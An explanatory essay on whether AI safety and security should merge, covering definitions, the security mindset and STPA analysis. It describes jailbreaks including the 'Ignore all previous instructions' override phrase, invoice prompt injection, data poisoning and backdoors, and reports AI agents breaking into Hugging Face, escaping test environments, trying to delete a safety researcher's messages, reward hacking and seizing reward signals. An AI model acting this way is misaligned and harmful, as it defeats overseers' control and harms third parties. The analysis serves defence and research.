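# Should AI safety and AI security be one discipline or two?

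## What safety and security mean, and what merging them would involve

AI safety aims to prevent an AI system from harming people or the world, whether or not anyone intends the harm. For example, a hospital has a safety problem if its diagnostic software misreads the scans of some groups of patients. AI security aims to protect an AI system, its data and its functions from deliberate attacks by people or programs. The hospital has a security problem if a thief copies patient records out of the same software. Each field has its own specialists and methods, and for a long time specialists in one could mostly ignore the other. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made that harder because a single failure now often involves both safety and security. This has led to several proposals for merging the two into one discipline.

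Not everyone accepts the definitions just given. The networking company Cisco (2025) observed that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define the terms inconsistently, and its own definition of AI safety includes ethics, fairness and transparency, which makes it much broader than the prevention of harm. Definitions also vary in older industries. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared those used in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Even so, most attempts to distinguish safety from security rely on one of two tests, neither of which is specific to AI. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020) found both already in common use in academic writing on hazardous industries.

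### Direction and intent

The direction test distinguishes safety from security by which way the harm travels. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety work as trying to stop a system from harming its surroundings, and security work as trying to protect the system from malicious outsiders. On this view, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and a chatbot that misleads its users are both safety problems. Security concerns properties of the system that somebody wants to protect, such as the secrecy of its training data or the correctness of its output when someone tampers with the input. Because this definition of security mentions only malicious outsiders, it depends on intent as well as direction. Bieder and Pettersen Gould record a version based on direction alone, in which security is the ability of the environment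 not to harm the system, so a flood in the server room would count as a security problem.

The intent test distinguishes safety from security by whether anyone meant the harm, regardless of the harm's direction. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. It involves an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

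They explain the difference with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. So that Bob can detect changes caused by noise, she also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message with a public formula: S = CRC(*m*), where CRC stands for "cyclic redundancy check". Bob computes CRC(*m′*) for the message *m′* he receives and compares the result with S. If the two differ, an error occurred in transmission. But a forger, Eve, could replace *m* with her own message and, because the formula is public, send the matching checksum. Bob's check would then pass. To prevent this, Alice can instead send a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Without *k*, Eve cannot compute the correct code for her message.

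Lin and colleagues conclude that the two problems need different tools: error-detecting and error-correcting codes for noise, and cryptography for forgery. But the example also suggests that these defences overlap. A message authentication code detects both forgery and random noise, while a checksum detects only noise. Defending against forgers therefore gives some protection against accidents, though a message authentication code can't repair a garbled message as an error-correcting code can. None of these tools helps if Alice wrote the wrong message.

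Misalignment is a similar failure in AI, in which a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is a room free of mess, and which disables its own vision so that it will not find any. Nobody forged the robot's instruction, and no noise corrupted it. Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no malicious person is involved.

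### Five cases

Engineers who want to protect something begin with a threat model, which states who or what could cause harm, with which abilities, and what needs protection. The term has a narrow and a wide use. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a threat model as an account of attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines threat modelling to also cover ways a system could cause harm without an attacker. Some of the following cases belong in a threat model only under the wider definition.

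| Case | By direction of protection | By intent |
|---|---|---|
| A medical model serves some patients worse because of bias | Safety | Safety |
| An attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it | Security for the break-in, safety for the crash | Security |
| A user tricks a chatbot into giving weapons instructions | Security for the broken safeguard, safety for any harm that follows | Security |
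| An attacker plants false records in training data | Security, and safety once the model harms someone | Security |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers unasked | Safety for the agent's developer, security for the other company | Safety, unless the agent itself counts as an attacker |

The biased medical model is easy to classify, since both tests put it under safety. But people who work on safety may still not address the problem. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered.

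The tests start to give different results with the hijacked car. The direction test classifies the case as both security and safety, because harm travels in both directions: the attacker compromises the car, and the car then injures people. Qi and colleagues treat this as a causal chain that starts with a security failure and ends in a safety failure. The intent test should classify the case as security alone, because the attacker meant the harm. Yet Lin and colleagues themselves call the crash a safety failure caused by a security breach, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of safety that covers only unintended harm. Reading "unintended" as "unintended by the manufacturer" would remove this conflict, but manufacturers do not intend the harm that attackers do with their products. Safety would then include the consequences of nearly every attack, and the definition would no longer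 separate it from security.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Jailbreaks can be surprisingly simple. Rescorla cites recent work in which researchers got past the safeguards of several models by rewriting the forbidden request as verse. Some critics dismiss such results, arguing that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken chatbot gives is too naive to help anyone. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard is itself a property of the system that the developer means to protect, so breaking it is a security failure even when the resulting danger is moderate. Under the direction test, there can be a security failure without a safety failure, which gives a reason to study the broken safeguard before models become capable enough for their answers to matter.

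The tests contradict each other in a slightly different case. Suppose the user downloads a model whose safeguards somebody else has already removed, asks for the same instructions, and gets them. This is misuse, the deliberate use of a working AI system to do harm, but nobody has attacked the system the user is running. The direction test makes it a matter of safety alone, which fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The intent test makes it a matter of security. Lin and colleagues also class deliberate misuse as a security matter, even though their formal definition of security refers to attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. Much of the argument about who should handle the risk of AI-assisted weapons depends on this disagreement. Some users' intent is also hard to classify.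 Rescorla points out that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives honest people a reason to push back with pleas such as "I will get fired if you don't help", and so to behave rather like jailbreakers.

Both tests classify an attacker's poisoning of training data as a security problem, but the intent test can be hard to apply in practice. Skewed diagnoses may come from an attacker who planted false records or from a hospital that collected records carelessly, and the doctor who sees the wrong diagnosis cannot tell which. An investigator would need to know something about a person who may never be found. The purer direction test would treat both cases as damage to the model from outside, but Qi and colleagues' version would count only the attack, because it requires malice.

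The remaining case is the agent, an AI system that can take actions on its own, such as running programs or sending messages. Rescorla puts misbehaving agents under safety so long as none of the parties is malicious, and mentions one that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. A break-in at another company is harder to classify, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer sees its system harming the world, while the company that was broken into sees an intruder, and its security staff will respond as they would to any other. So the direction test depends on whose system one has in mind, and the intent test depends on whether a machine can intend anything in the relevant sense.

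### Languages with one word for both

Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues cite Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost*, and Spiekermann adds German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Swedish *säkerhet*. This might suggest that the distinction is an accident of English. Two Chinese scholars have drawn opposite lessons from the shared word.

Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means the avoidance of damage from any cause, and connects the word to a way of thinking. Chinese strategists assume that deliberate attacks and accidents are sometimes linked and should be handled together, whereas English speakers assume that the two can be separated. Li's example is China's practice of keeping its nuclear weapons at a low level of alert. A higher level might deter enemies better, but it would also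 make an accidental launch more likely, and a planner who considers both dangers together will weigh one against the other.

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, argues that using the single word *anquan* for both safety and security causes problems for engineers, and proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word with connotations of guarding, for security. In Zhao's example, a manufacturer claims to have dealt with every hazard it has identified in a self-driving car. An attacker could defeat that claim by getting past the signature check on a software update and changing the thresholds of the car's perception system. If the review documents describe this only as an *anquan* problem, Zhao argues, the reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards was complete but never ask for a threat model or for evidence about the signature check. The example is invented, and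 Zhao reports no count of reviews that went wrong in this way, but it shows how a shared word could lead reviewers to overlook security. The same thing could happen in English if people began to use "safety" for everything.

Neither argument refutes the other, because Li describes decisions in which someone must trade one danger against another, while Zhao describes collecting evidence, where it helps to know which expert to ask. Translation raises a further problem. Qi and colleagues report that in nuclear diplomacy, American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, since the latter could expose weaknesses in their own systems. The officials therefore had to explain the difference to partners who had one word for both. An agreement on "AI safety" that included security without saying so could surprise governments that have learned to expect the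 separation.

### How the research communities grew apart

Lin and colleagues trace AI safety to the mid-2000s, when it took shape around the question of how to keep hypothetical, highly intelligent machines controllable and beneficial. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned attention to accidents in ordinary machine learning and treated security as a neighbouring field. Security researchers studied attacks such as altering an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it, putting false records in training data, and querying a model to extract private text. Funders reinforced the split. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded such research separately. Qi and colleagues searched one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama language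 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to attacks on AI. By then people in each field had also begun to treat the other's work as part of their own. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed many security problems as part of AI safety, and in 2023 Joseph Thacker, writing from the security side, classed AI safety as part of AI security.

### What "merging" can mean

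AI safety and AI security could be merged at at least four levels, and an argument for doing so at one level does not necessarily apply to the others.

The least demanding kind of merger is one of vocabulary. The strong form uses a single word for both, as Chinese does. The mild form keeps two words and defines each within one scheme, as Cisco does when it calls safety and security complementary dimensions of a "unified risk framework". Qi and colleagues also want a common frame of reference, because scholars may campaign for "AI safety" rules with defence against attackers in mind, and officials who use the term more narrowly may then write rules that leave such defence out.

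A single research field would require much more: shared training, journals and grants, and some agreement about what counts as a good result. The main obstacle is the difference in methods. Safety researchers tend to estimate how often a system fails under ordinary conditions, while security researchers look for the worst failure an attacker could cause.

Companies could also merge the engineering process and leave the professions as they are. Co-engineering means analysing a product's safety and security requirements together, or at least in coordinated processes, while the product is still being designed. Lin and colleagues recommend, for instance, that testers look for both accidental failures and exploitable weaknesses. Zhao favours a looser arrangement, proposed by Johnson and Kelly, in which each side does its own work and gives the other the information it needs.

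Finally, a government or company can merge institutions by giving both jobs to one agency, department or set of rules. Bieder and Pettersen Gould found many organisations hesitating between a single unit and two. In aviation, the European Union's safety agency and the French civil aviation authority had both taken on security as well, with very little research to guide them. Sharing an employer need not change the work much. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that security screeners and safety personnel at airports have different training, use different technologies and work in completely different ways.

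Several of the people just mentioned favour some of these mergers and reject others. Zhao wants separate terms and separate disciplines but supports joint analysis. Lin and colleagues insist that safety and security are distinct disciplines but want one framework for managing the risks. A government could also make one institution responsible for both without changing how researchers work.

Four positions follow. Those who want one discipline led by security hold that AI systems will face attackers who adapt, and may come to behave like attackers themselves, so security habits should govern the whole field. Those who want one discipline led by safety see an attack as one of many ways people lose control of a hazardous system, and would make security part of safety engineering. Those who want two coordinated disciplines think the methods differ too much for either to absorb the other, and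 would rather have them communicate well. Some critics object mainly to a security framing, which they argue takes attention and money away from harms that have no attacker, such as discrimination.

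## The case for one discipline led by security

People who want security to lead the whole field start from situations in which somebody, or something, is looking for a way past a safeguard. They rarely set out the full argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Capable AI systems, and the people who misuse them, search for gaps in safeguards.
2. Tests on ordinary inputs reveal little about how a safeguard will stand up to a search.
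3. Security specialists have decades of practice at defending systems against people who search.
4. People who work on AI safety should therefore adopt security's methods and institutions.

The first premise is easy to accept about people, because someone who wants weapons instructions from a chatbot can try one phrasing after another until one works. AI systems also search, in that training rewards them for reaching a result and they sometimes reach it in a way nobody intended. Critics dispute whether this makes a misaligned system much like a human attacker. The next two premises depend on what is special about defending against a search. Much of the writing about this concerns a habit of thought called the security mindset.

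### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) illustrated the idea with a toy ant farm. The farm came without ants, and the buyer filled in a card with an address where the company would send some. Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger gave it. He argued that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how someone could make them fail. He suspected that this habit is far harder to teach than technical knowledge such as cryptography.

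Several commenters objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security specialists consider failures that someone causes on purpose. He conceded that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be far more common than malicious ones.

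Whether a failure is deliberate matters because an attacker can find flaws that random inputs would almost never trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated this with numbers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. One speaker, a security professional called Coral, imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input will do so with probability 10¹⁰⁰/10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the first failure would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program doesn't choose inputs at random and may find a bad one quickly.

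The numbers are invented, and AI systems fail far more often than this. As Rescorla notes, they can misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, so ordinary tests are still worth running. But good results are weak evidence about what a determined searcher will find. Coral adds that the argument doesn't depend on hostility, because any process that strongly selects for unusual outcomes will push a system into states its designers never imagined. This lets Yudkowsky apply the argument to AI.

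Coral also thinks that imagining attacks and blocking them, which she calls ordinary paranoia, is the easier half of the security mindset. The harder half is removing assumptions that could be false. Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk, and perhaps encrypts that key with a second hidden one. But an attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read every key. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still can't log in, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

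Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI system that improves itself while its programmers sleep. When someone told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power that fast, he replied that nobody should have to guess. He said the programmers should make the system measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until one of them has checked it.

This way of thinking also explains why security specialists worry about faults that seem harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes companies that sent email from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies and undelivered messages, some of which contained bank statements or details of military sites in Iraq. Using a domain they controlled would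 have protected the companies without their having to predict whether stray replies were dangerous.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, uses logic to describe the difference between engineering and security. A bridge engineer has to find one design *d* that stands up: ∃*d* Stands(*d*). A cryptographer has to find a design against which every attack *a* within the opponent's reach will fail: ∃*d* ∀*a* Fails(*a*, *d*). The second task is harder, and success is also harder to confirm, because no number of failed attacks proves that every attack will fail. The comparison is only a metaphor, since a bridge must also survive many different loads, though nobody chooses those loads to make it collapse.

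A designer who gives an AI system something to maximise faces a similar problem, because the designer is implicitly claiming that no unwanted behaviour would score higher than the intended one. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay asked what a very good searcher would do, and pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from the programmers. AIXI would then be doing exactly what its definition specifies, with no outside attacker involved.

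### Safety training as an arms race

Yudkowsky was writing about systems that did not yet exist. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about chatbots already in use. Developers train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples that include requests it should refuse. The paper compares fine-tuning to an arms race in computer security. Someone finds a jailbreak, the developer patches it, and many similar jailbreaks still work.

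Attackers have the advantage because attacking takes less work than defending. Bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while a defence takes substantial research and often fails against the next kind of attack. Williams-King and colleagues cite a comparison of nine attacks and four defences in which the defences were "generally ineffective". They also report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

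They trace this weakness to a design flaw with a close parallel in older software. In the programming language C, a programmer can reserve 100 places in memory for a list, numbered 0 to 99, and then mistakenly write to place 100. Instead of stopping, the program may overwrite whatever is next in memory, and a skilled attacker can use such errors to take over the computer. Errors in handling memory make up about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of research on defences for C and its relatives. Languages such as Rust and Python rule out these errors in normal use. Language models have a comparable flaw, because the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as a single string. By analogy, developers should separate the two by design, so that they don't have to teach the model to recognise every trick.

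Williams-King and colleagues also criticize developers for adding safety after they have built the model. In one test, GPT-4o refused to name tools for attacking a car when asked in Japanese, but listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver when the same Japanese question requested an answer in English. They suggest that the safety training may have included examples in each language but none that mixed them. In a second test, they disguised a request as a string of encoded characters. This is weaker evidence because the model's reply began with "definitely" but was otherwise close to nonsense.

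Some of their analogies are also less convincing. They compare reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by means its designers did not intend, to a network operator announcing false routes to divert internet traffic. Their AI example is OpenAI's o1-preview model. When the software containing the challenge failed to start during a hacking exercise, the model scanned the network, found the service that managed the exercise, and used it to start the challenge. But o1-preview was pursuing the goal its testers had set, whereas the dishonest operator has its own aims. A comparison with malicious software is closer. Some malware behaves well when it detects that it is running on an analyst's test machine, and a misaligned model might do the same during a safety test.

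The paper recommends "more principled" design. It says developers should check an AI system's proposed actions with separate software, and should not treat good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour elsewhere. Where a failure could be catastrophic, they should look for mathematical proofs of safety, or at least limits on the probability of harm. The paper acknowledges that the theorems people most care about involve human intentions, which are very hard to express formally. Most of the designs it recommends for highly capable systems come from AI safety researchers. Security supplies the history of failed patches and the preference for removing whole classes of fault, but it has no finished method for building a safe model.

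### What security would bring

Recent events provide a more practical argument for premise four. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, discussed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that basic, well-known security practices would have prevented both the break-in and similar incidents at other laboratories. Saxe did not work at OpenAI, so he is not a direct witness, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because he has since co-founded a security company. But he had run similar experiments at Meta, and he says that teams training models were under so much pressure to release new ones that their security resembled that of a graduate students' computer lab.

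Threat modelling would help make vague claims of safety more specific. A developer may call a model safe without specifying whether that means safe with careless users, with determined criminals, or if the model itself is misaligned. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the stages of an attack on machine learning systems, which developers can use to look for weaknesses in their defences. The catalogue is less useful for harms that don't involve an attacker.

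A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Its independence matters because people are bad at finding flaws in their own ideas. Arbital gives the example of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI system rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. But the system could earn far more reward by arranging to receive encrypted streams of zeros and then the key, which makes them trivial to compress. Arbital advises asking anyone who claims expertise in AI safety which proposals they have broken. Security practitioners already test language models this way. One who wrote for SecurityBrief had run automated attacks on 24 leading or near-leading models.

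The rule of least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its task requires. In AI safety, this limits the damage an agent can do if it pursues the wrong aim. The dialogue in MIRI's series recommends a strict version, in which a system may use only methods that its operator has approved and must wait for permission to use new ones. However, the rule can make training less realistic as well as safer. OpenAI's agents could download software packages from the internet during training, as human programmers do, and Saxe told ChinaTalk that this was part of the reason they escaped.

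Because any single safeguard can fail, a layered defence uses several. Saxe lists several possible layers for an AI system: training the model not to want to break into other companies, monitoring its internal state, reading its written reasoning, checking the tools it uses, and running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can do. But layers that share a weakness can all fail together, as Coral's hidden keys illustrate. Coral wants one main defence that ought to hold by itself, with others behind it in case it doesn't.

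Incident response means noticing a problem, containing it, and removing its cause. AI developers need this so that small failures serve as warnings. According to Saxe, models had broken out of their test environments within OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI detected those cases but wrongly believed it had fixed the problem. Lin and colleagues want developers to monitor systems for both dangerous malfunctions and signs of a break-in, which would help when nobody yet knows which has occurred. Incentives matter too. In *Security Mindset*, a post on the lessons of software security for AI alignment, a veteran practitioner who writes as elspood recalls a company that threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a report of a security defect without fixing the defect.

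Vulnerability databases give known flaws public names and descriptions. Without them, one AI developer may not learn that a jailbreak has worked on another developer's model. The databases also let people count flaws by type, which is how they know that memory errors are so common. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, could give the bloggers who collect jailbreaks a reason to tell the developer. Both practices depend on rules about who learns of a flaw and when.

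Certification is supposed to help employers find competent people, and *AI security*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that people with security experience are in short supply within AI safety. But if Schneier is right that the mindset is harder to teach than the technical knowledge, an exam may certify people who have the knowledge but lack the mindset. Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that managers who lack the skill can't easily tell which applicants have it, and that an adviser they can ignore won't be much use. For a new kind of system that has to withstand attack, Coral wants three experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a co-founder, which would change a company's leadership as well as its methods. She also expects the work to add at least 50% to the development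 time, or two years if that is less.

### Borrowing or merging

Most people who make this case ask AI safety researchers to borrow from security rather than merge with it. The clearest exception is *AI Safety Is Just Security Engineering With Extra Steps* (2023), whose author worked in NATO cyber defence before moving to startups. The author complains that philosophers and executives dominate the discussion of AI safety while engineers release products with no checks on inputs or outputs. The author sees AI safety as simply a security engineering problem, to be solved by defining what must never happen, building controls to prevent it, and monitoring for violations.

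Yet the essay's first requirement is reliability, defined as avoiding confident errors and making uncertainty visible. A model can make a confident error without an attacker. The essay's merger of safety and security seems to work only because "security engineering" has come to mean careful engineering in general. Security is also the broader term in Joseph Thacker's classification.

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as writing that every alignment problem is a security problem, and vice versa. He argues that an AI system in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that remain stable when adversaries interfere with them. He also argues that if a very capable system could fail badly by itself, an adversary will probably cause the same failure first. But Christiano was suggesting where to look for present-day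 analogies to long-term problems. Even if the two fields share all their problems, they may still need different methods, as doctors and epidemiologists do when they study influenza.

The other advocates are more modest. Williams-King and colleagues conclude only that a better understanding of cybersecurity would help people develop new safety techniques. CSET's *Securing AI Makes for Safer AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, presents security as a contribution to safety. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* calls computer security one of the best case studies for alignment and notes that people have written little connecting the two. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* is by a practitioner with a background in Australia's signals intelligence agency. The practitioner's field, adversarial machine learning, includes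 over a hundred techniques for making models misbehave. *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, by another practitioner, who has 15 years in security, points out that security specialists work throughout the economy rather than mainly at the companies that build the underlying tools, and suggests that AI safety specialists should spread out too.

This modesty is justified. Arbital says that the first line of defence should be an AI system that does not want to hurt anyone, and that this has no strong counterpart in computer security. A bank has no say in what burglars want, but an AI developer has some influence over what its system will try to do. Saxe makes a similar point from the security side. After criticising the laboratories' security, he told ChinaTalk that "it's not just security" and that developers also have to align the models themselves.

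The four premises therefore support a good deal of borrowing, but a merger would require a fifth. Supporters of a merger would have to show either that nearly all AI safety problems involve someone searching for gaps, or that security's methods also work well when nobody is searching. The biased medical model counts against both claims. The patients it serves badly arrive at the hospital without anyone looking for them, and the way to find the error is to compare the model's results across groups of patients.

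### Security's own record

Critics can also attack the third premise. Security specialists have had decades of practice, and people still routinely break into computers. The record is especially poor in the branch of security closest to AI. Researchers wrote some 9,000 papers on altered images that fool classifiers, and Williams-King and colleagues report that none produced a satisfactory long-term defence. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher in that field, presented its history to alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale".

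In MIRI's dialogue, Amber raises this objection, and Coral replies that people with the security mindset sometimes fail, while people without it always fail if the system is at all complex. "Always" is an exaggeration, and Coral offers no count of projects of either kind. But she is right to compare the two, since the question is whether AI developers would do better with security's methods than without them. The escapes that Saxe describes suggest that they would. A record of failure can also be useful. Programmers learned from decades of unsuccessful defences against memory errors that they should change languages.

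The objection that security usually works by keeping losses tolerable is harder to answer. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in fraud prevention points out that large companies accept some fraud every year because it is a tiny fraction of their costs and stopping more of it would cost too much. Coral accepts that when software can't do much damage, it is often sensible to fix bugs as they appear. Nobody could take that approach to an irreversible AI failure. Arbital says that a security professional asked for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should answer that the fate of the world shouldn't depend on that.

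Of the examples in these sources, NASA has the most impressive record of preventing failures. Professional software typically contains 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spends about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines and achieves 0.01 bugs per thousand. That is about four bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the typical rate. But as Arbital acknowledges, NASA is not guarding against intelligent adversaries. It reached this standard because a spacecraft has to work the first time, which is a safety engineering concern.

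## The case for one discipline led by safety

People who want safety to lead the field start from the harm and work backwards to its causes. An overdose from an infusion pump can kill a patient whether a programmer made a mistake or a hacker changed the setting. On this view, attacks are one cause of harm among many, and security is the part of safety work that deals with them.

Two groups argue for a single discipline led by safety, but they want different kinds of merger. Some AI researchers use "AI safety" for a broad research field that includes security problems. System safety engineers, from industries such as aviation, offer a method for analyzing accidents and attacks together. The engineers' merger would mainly change how companies design products.

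### "AI safety" as an umbrella term

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, define their field as machine learning research aimed at making the technology's adoption more beneficial, with an emphasis on rare and long-term risks. The definition doesn't mention intent, and attackers appear throughout the research they propose. They want models that withstand adversaries as well as freak events, and monitoring that detects malicious users and backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker has trained into a model. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They also want to use machine learning to defend computers, because an attacker who controls the ordinary software around an AI system may be able to control the system too.

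Hendrycks and colleagues argue for studying safety and security problems together partly because the same tools may help with several of them. A detector of unusual activity can warn an operator about a malfunction, and it can also expose misuse, since malicious users have a reason to try new methods. Alignment also involves something like an attack. Developers who can't write down exactly what they want may train one neural network to score the behaviour of another. The second network then searches for behaviour that scores highly and may find the first one's mistakes, much as an attacker searches for an image that fools a classifier. Yudkowsky used a similar argument about search to recommend the habits of security professionals, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it to bring research on attacks into safety.

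They also suggest that a model built to withstand the worst inputs an attacker could choose may handle rare natural events better. That may be true of some defences, but resistance to the worst attack is a poor rule for choosing between them. Qi and colleagues warn that developers who care only about strong attackers may reject a cheap measure because a determined person could get around it, even though it would prevent many accidents.

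The International AI Safety Report also uses "safety" broadly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into "risks from malicious use", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; "risks from malfunctions", such as unreliable systems and loss of control; and "systemic risks", such as effects on the labour market. Attacks on AI systems themselves, such as the poisoning of training data, are the main concern of AI security as most specialists define it, but the report has no category specifically for them.

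### Accidents and attacks as losses of control

System safety engineers treat an accident as a failure to control a whole system of people, rules and machines. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) defines safety as freedom from losses, a definition the American defence industry introduced after the Second World War. The people with a stake in a system decide what counts as a loss, which might be death, pollution, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. The definition includes security because it doesn't limit what causes the loss. Leveson accepts that people can define words however they like, but she judges definitions by whether they help engineers solve the problem.

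The parts of a complicated system can be dangerous in combination even when each works as its designer intended. System safety engineers therefore ask what constraints the whole system must obey, and who or what enforces them. Traditionally, engineers have instead explained an accident as a chain of events in which preventing any one event would have prevented the accident. Security specialists often describe an attack similarly, as an intruder getting past one barrier after another.

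Anyone who controls something needs an accurate picture of its current state. A fighter pilot might shoot down a friendly aircraft after mistaking it for an enemy, either because its identification signal failed or because an enemy faked a hostile one. A second, independent way of identifying aircraft might prevent the mistake in both cases.

This gives designers a reason to leave attackers until late in the analysis. They usually know little about potential attackers and can't control them, but they know their own system and can change it. A list of unacceptable losses is also much shorter than a list of possible threats. The hospital described earlier can't tell whether somebody planted false records in its training data, but with this approach it can still require a check of the model against records from a trusted source before doctors use it.

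### An agent that pays invoices

The best-known method in this tradition is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has a security version called STPA-Sec. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies STPA to AI, describes a four-step process. An invented example shows how the steps work. A company gives an AI agent access to its payments. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, compares them with the company's purchase orders, and instructs a payment service to send the money. A finance manager must approve any payment above $10,000.

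The analyst begins with losses and hazards. The company might want to avoid three losses: losing money, losing a supplier, and revealing the terms of its contracts. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Here the hazards might be as follows:

- H1: The system sends money that the company does not owe.
- H2: A valid invoice remains unpaid after its due date.
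- H3: The system sends contract terms to someone who has no right to see them.

In STPA, the analyst reverses a hazard to produce a constraint, such as "the system must not send money that the company does not owe". The analyst assumes the worst outside conditions and does not have to estimate how often they occur. In this respect, STPA already resembles the worst-case reasoning of security specialists.

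The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The manager sets the agent's rules and approves large payments, and the agent commands the payment service, which moves the money. Confirmations and account balances return to the agent, which writes summaries for the manager. A weakness can already be visible in the drawing. If the manager sees only the agent's summary of an invoice, the manager's approval is not an independent check on the agent.

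In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four main possibilities, which look like this for the command to pay:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it should not | It pays an invoice that the company does not owe | H1 |
| The agent does not give it when it should | It ignores a valid invoice | H2 |
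| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It pays for goods before the warehouse finds that half are missing | H1 |
| The agent continues it too long or stops it too soon | It keeps making a monthly payment after the contract ends | H1 |

The analyst looks for causes only in the fourth step. For the first row of the table, a supplier may have sent the same invoice twice, the agent may have misread a figure, or an employee may have forgotten to cancel a purchase order. If the developers rewarded the agent for clearing invoices quickly, it may have learned to accept doubtful ones, which would be a case of misalignment. An analyst using STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes. A fraudster could forge an invoice, or hide instructions in one for the agent to pay a different account. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

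Accidents and attacks are the same until this last step, where the attacker enters, and they often have the same remedy. The company could install separate software that allows one payment per purchase order, and only to bank accounts that an employee has confirmed by telephone. This would stop the duplicate invoice, the forged one and the hidden instruction.

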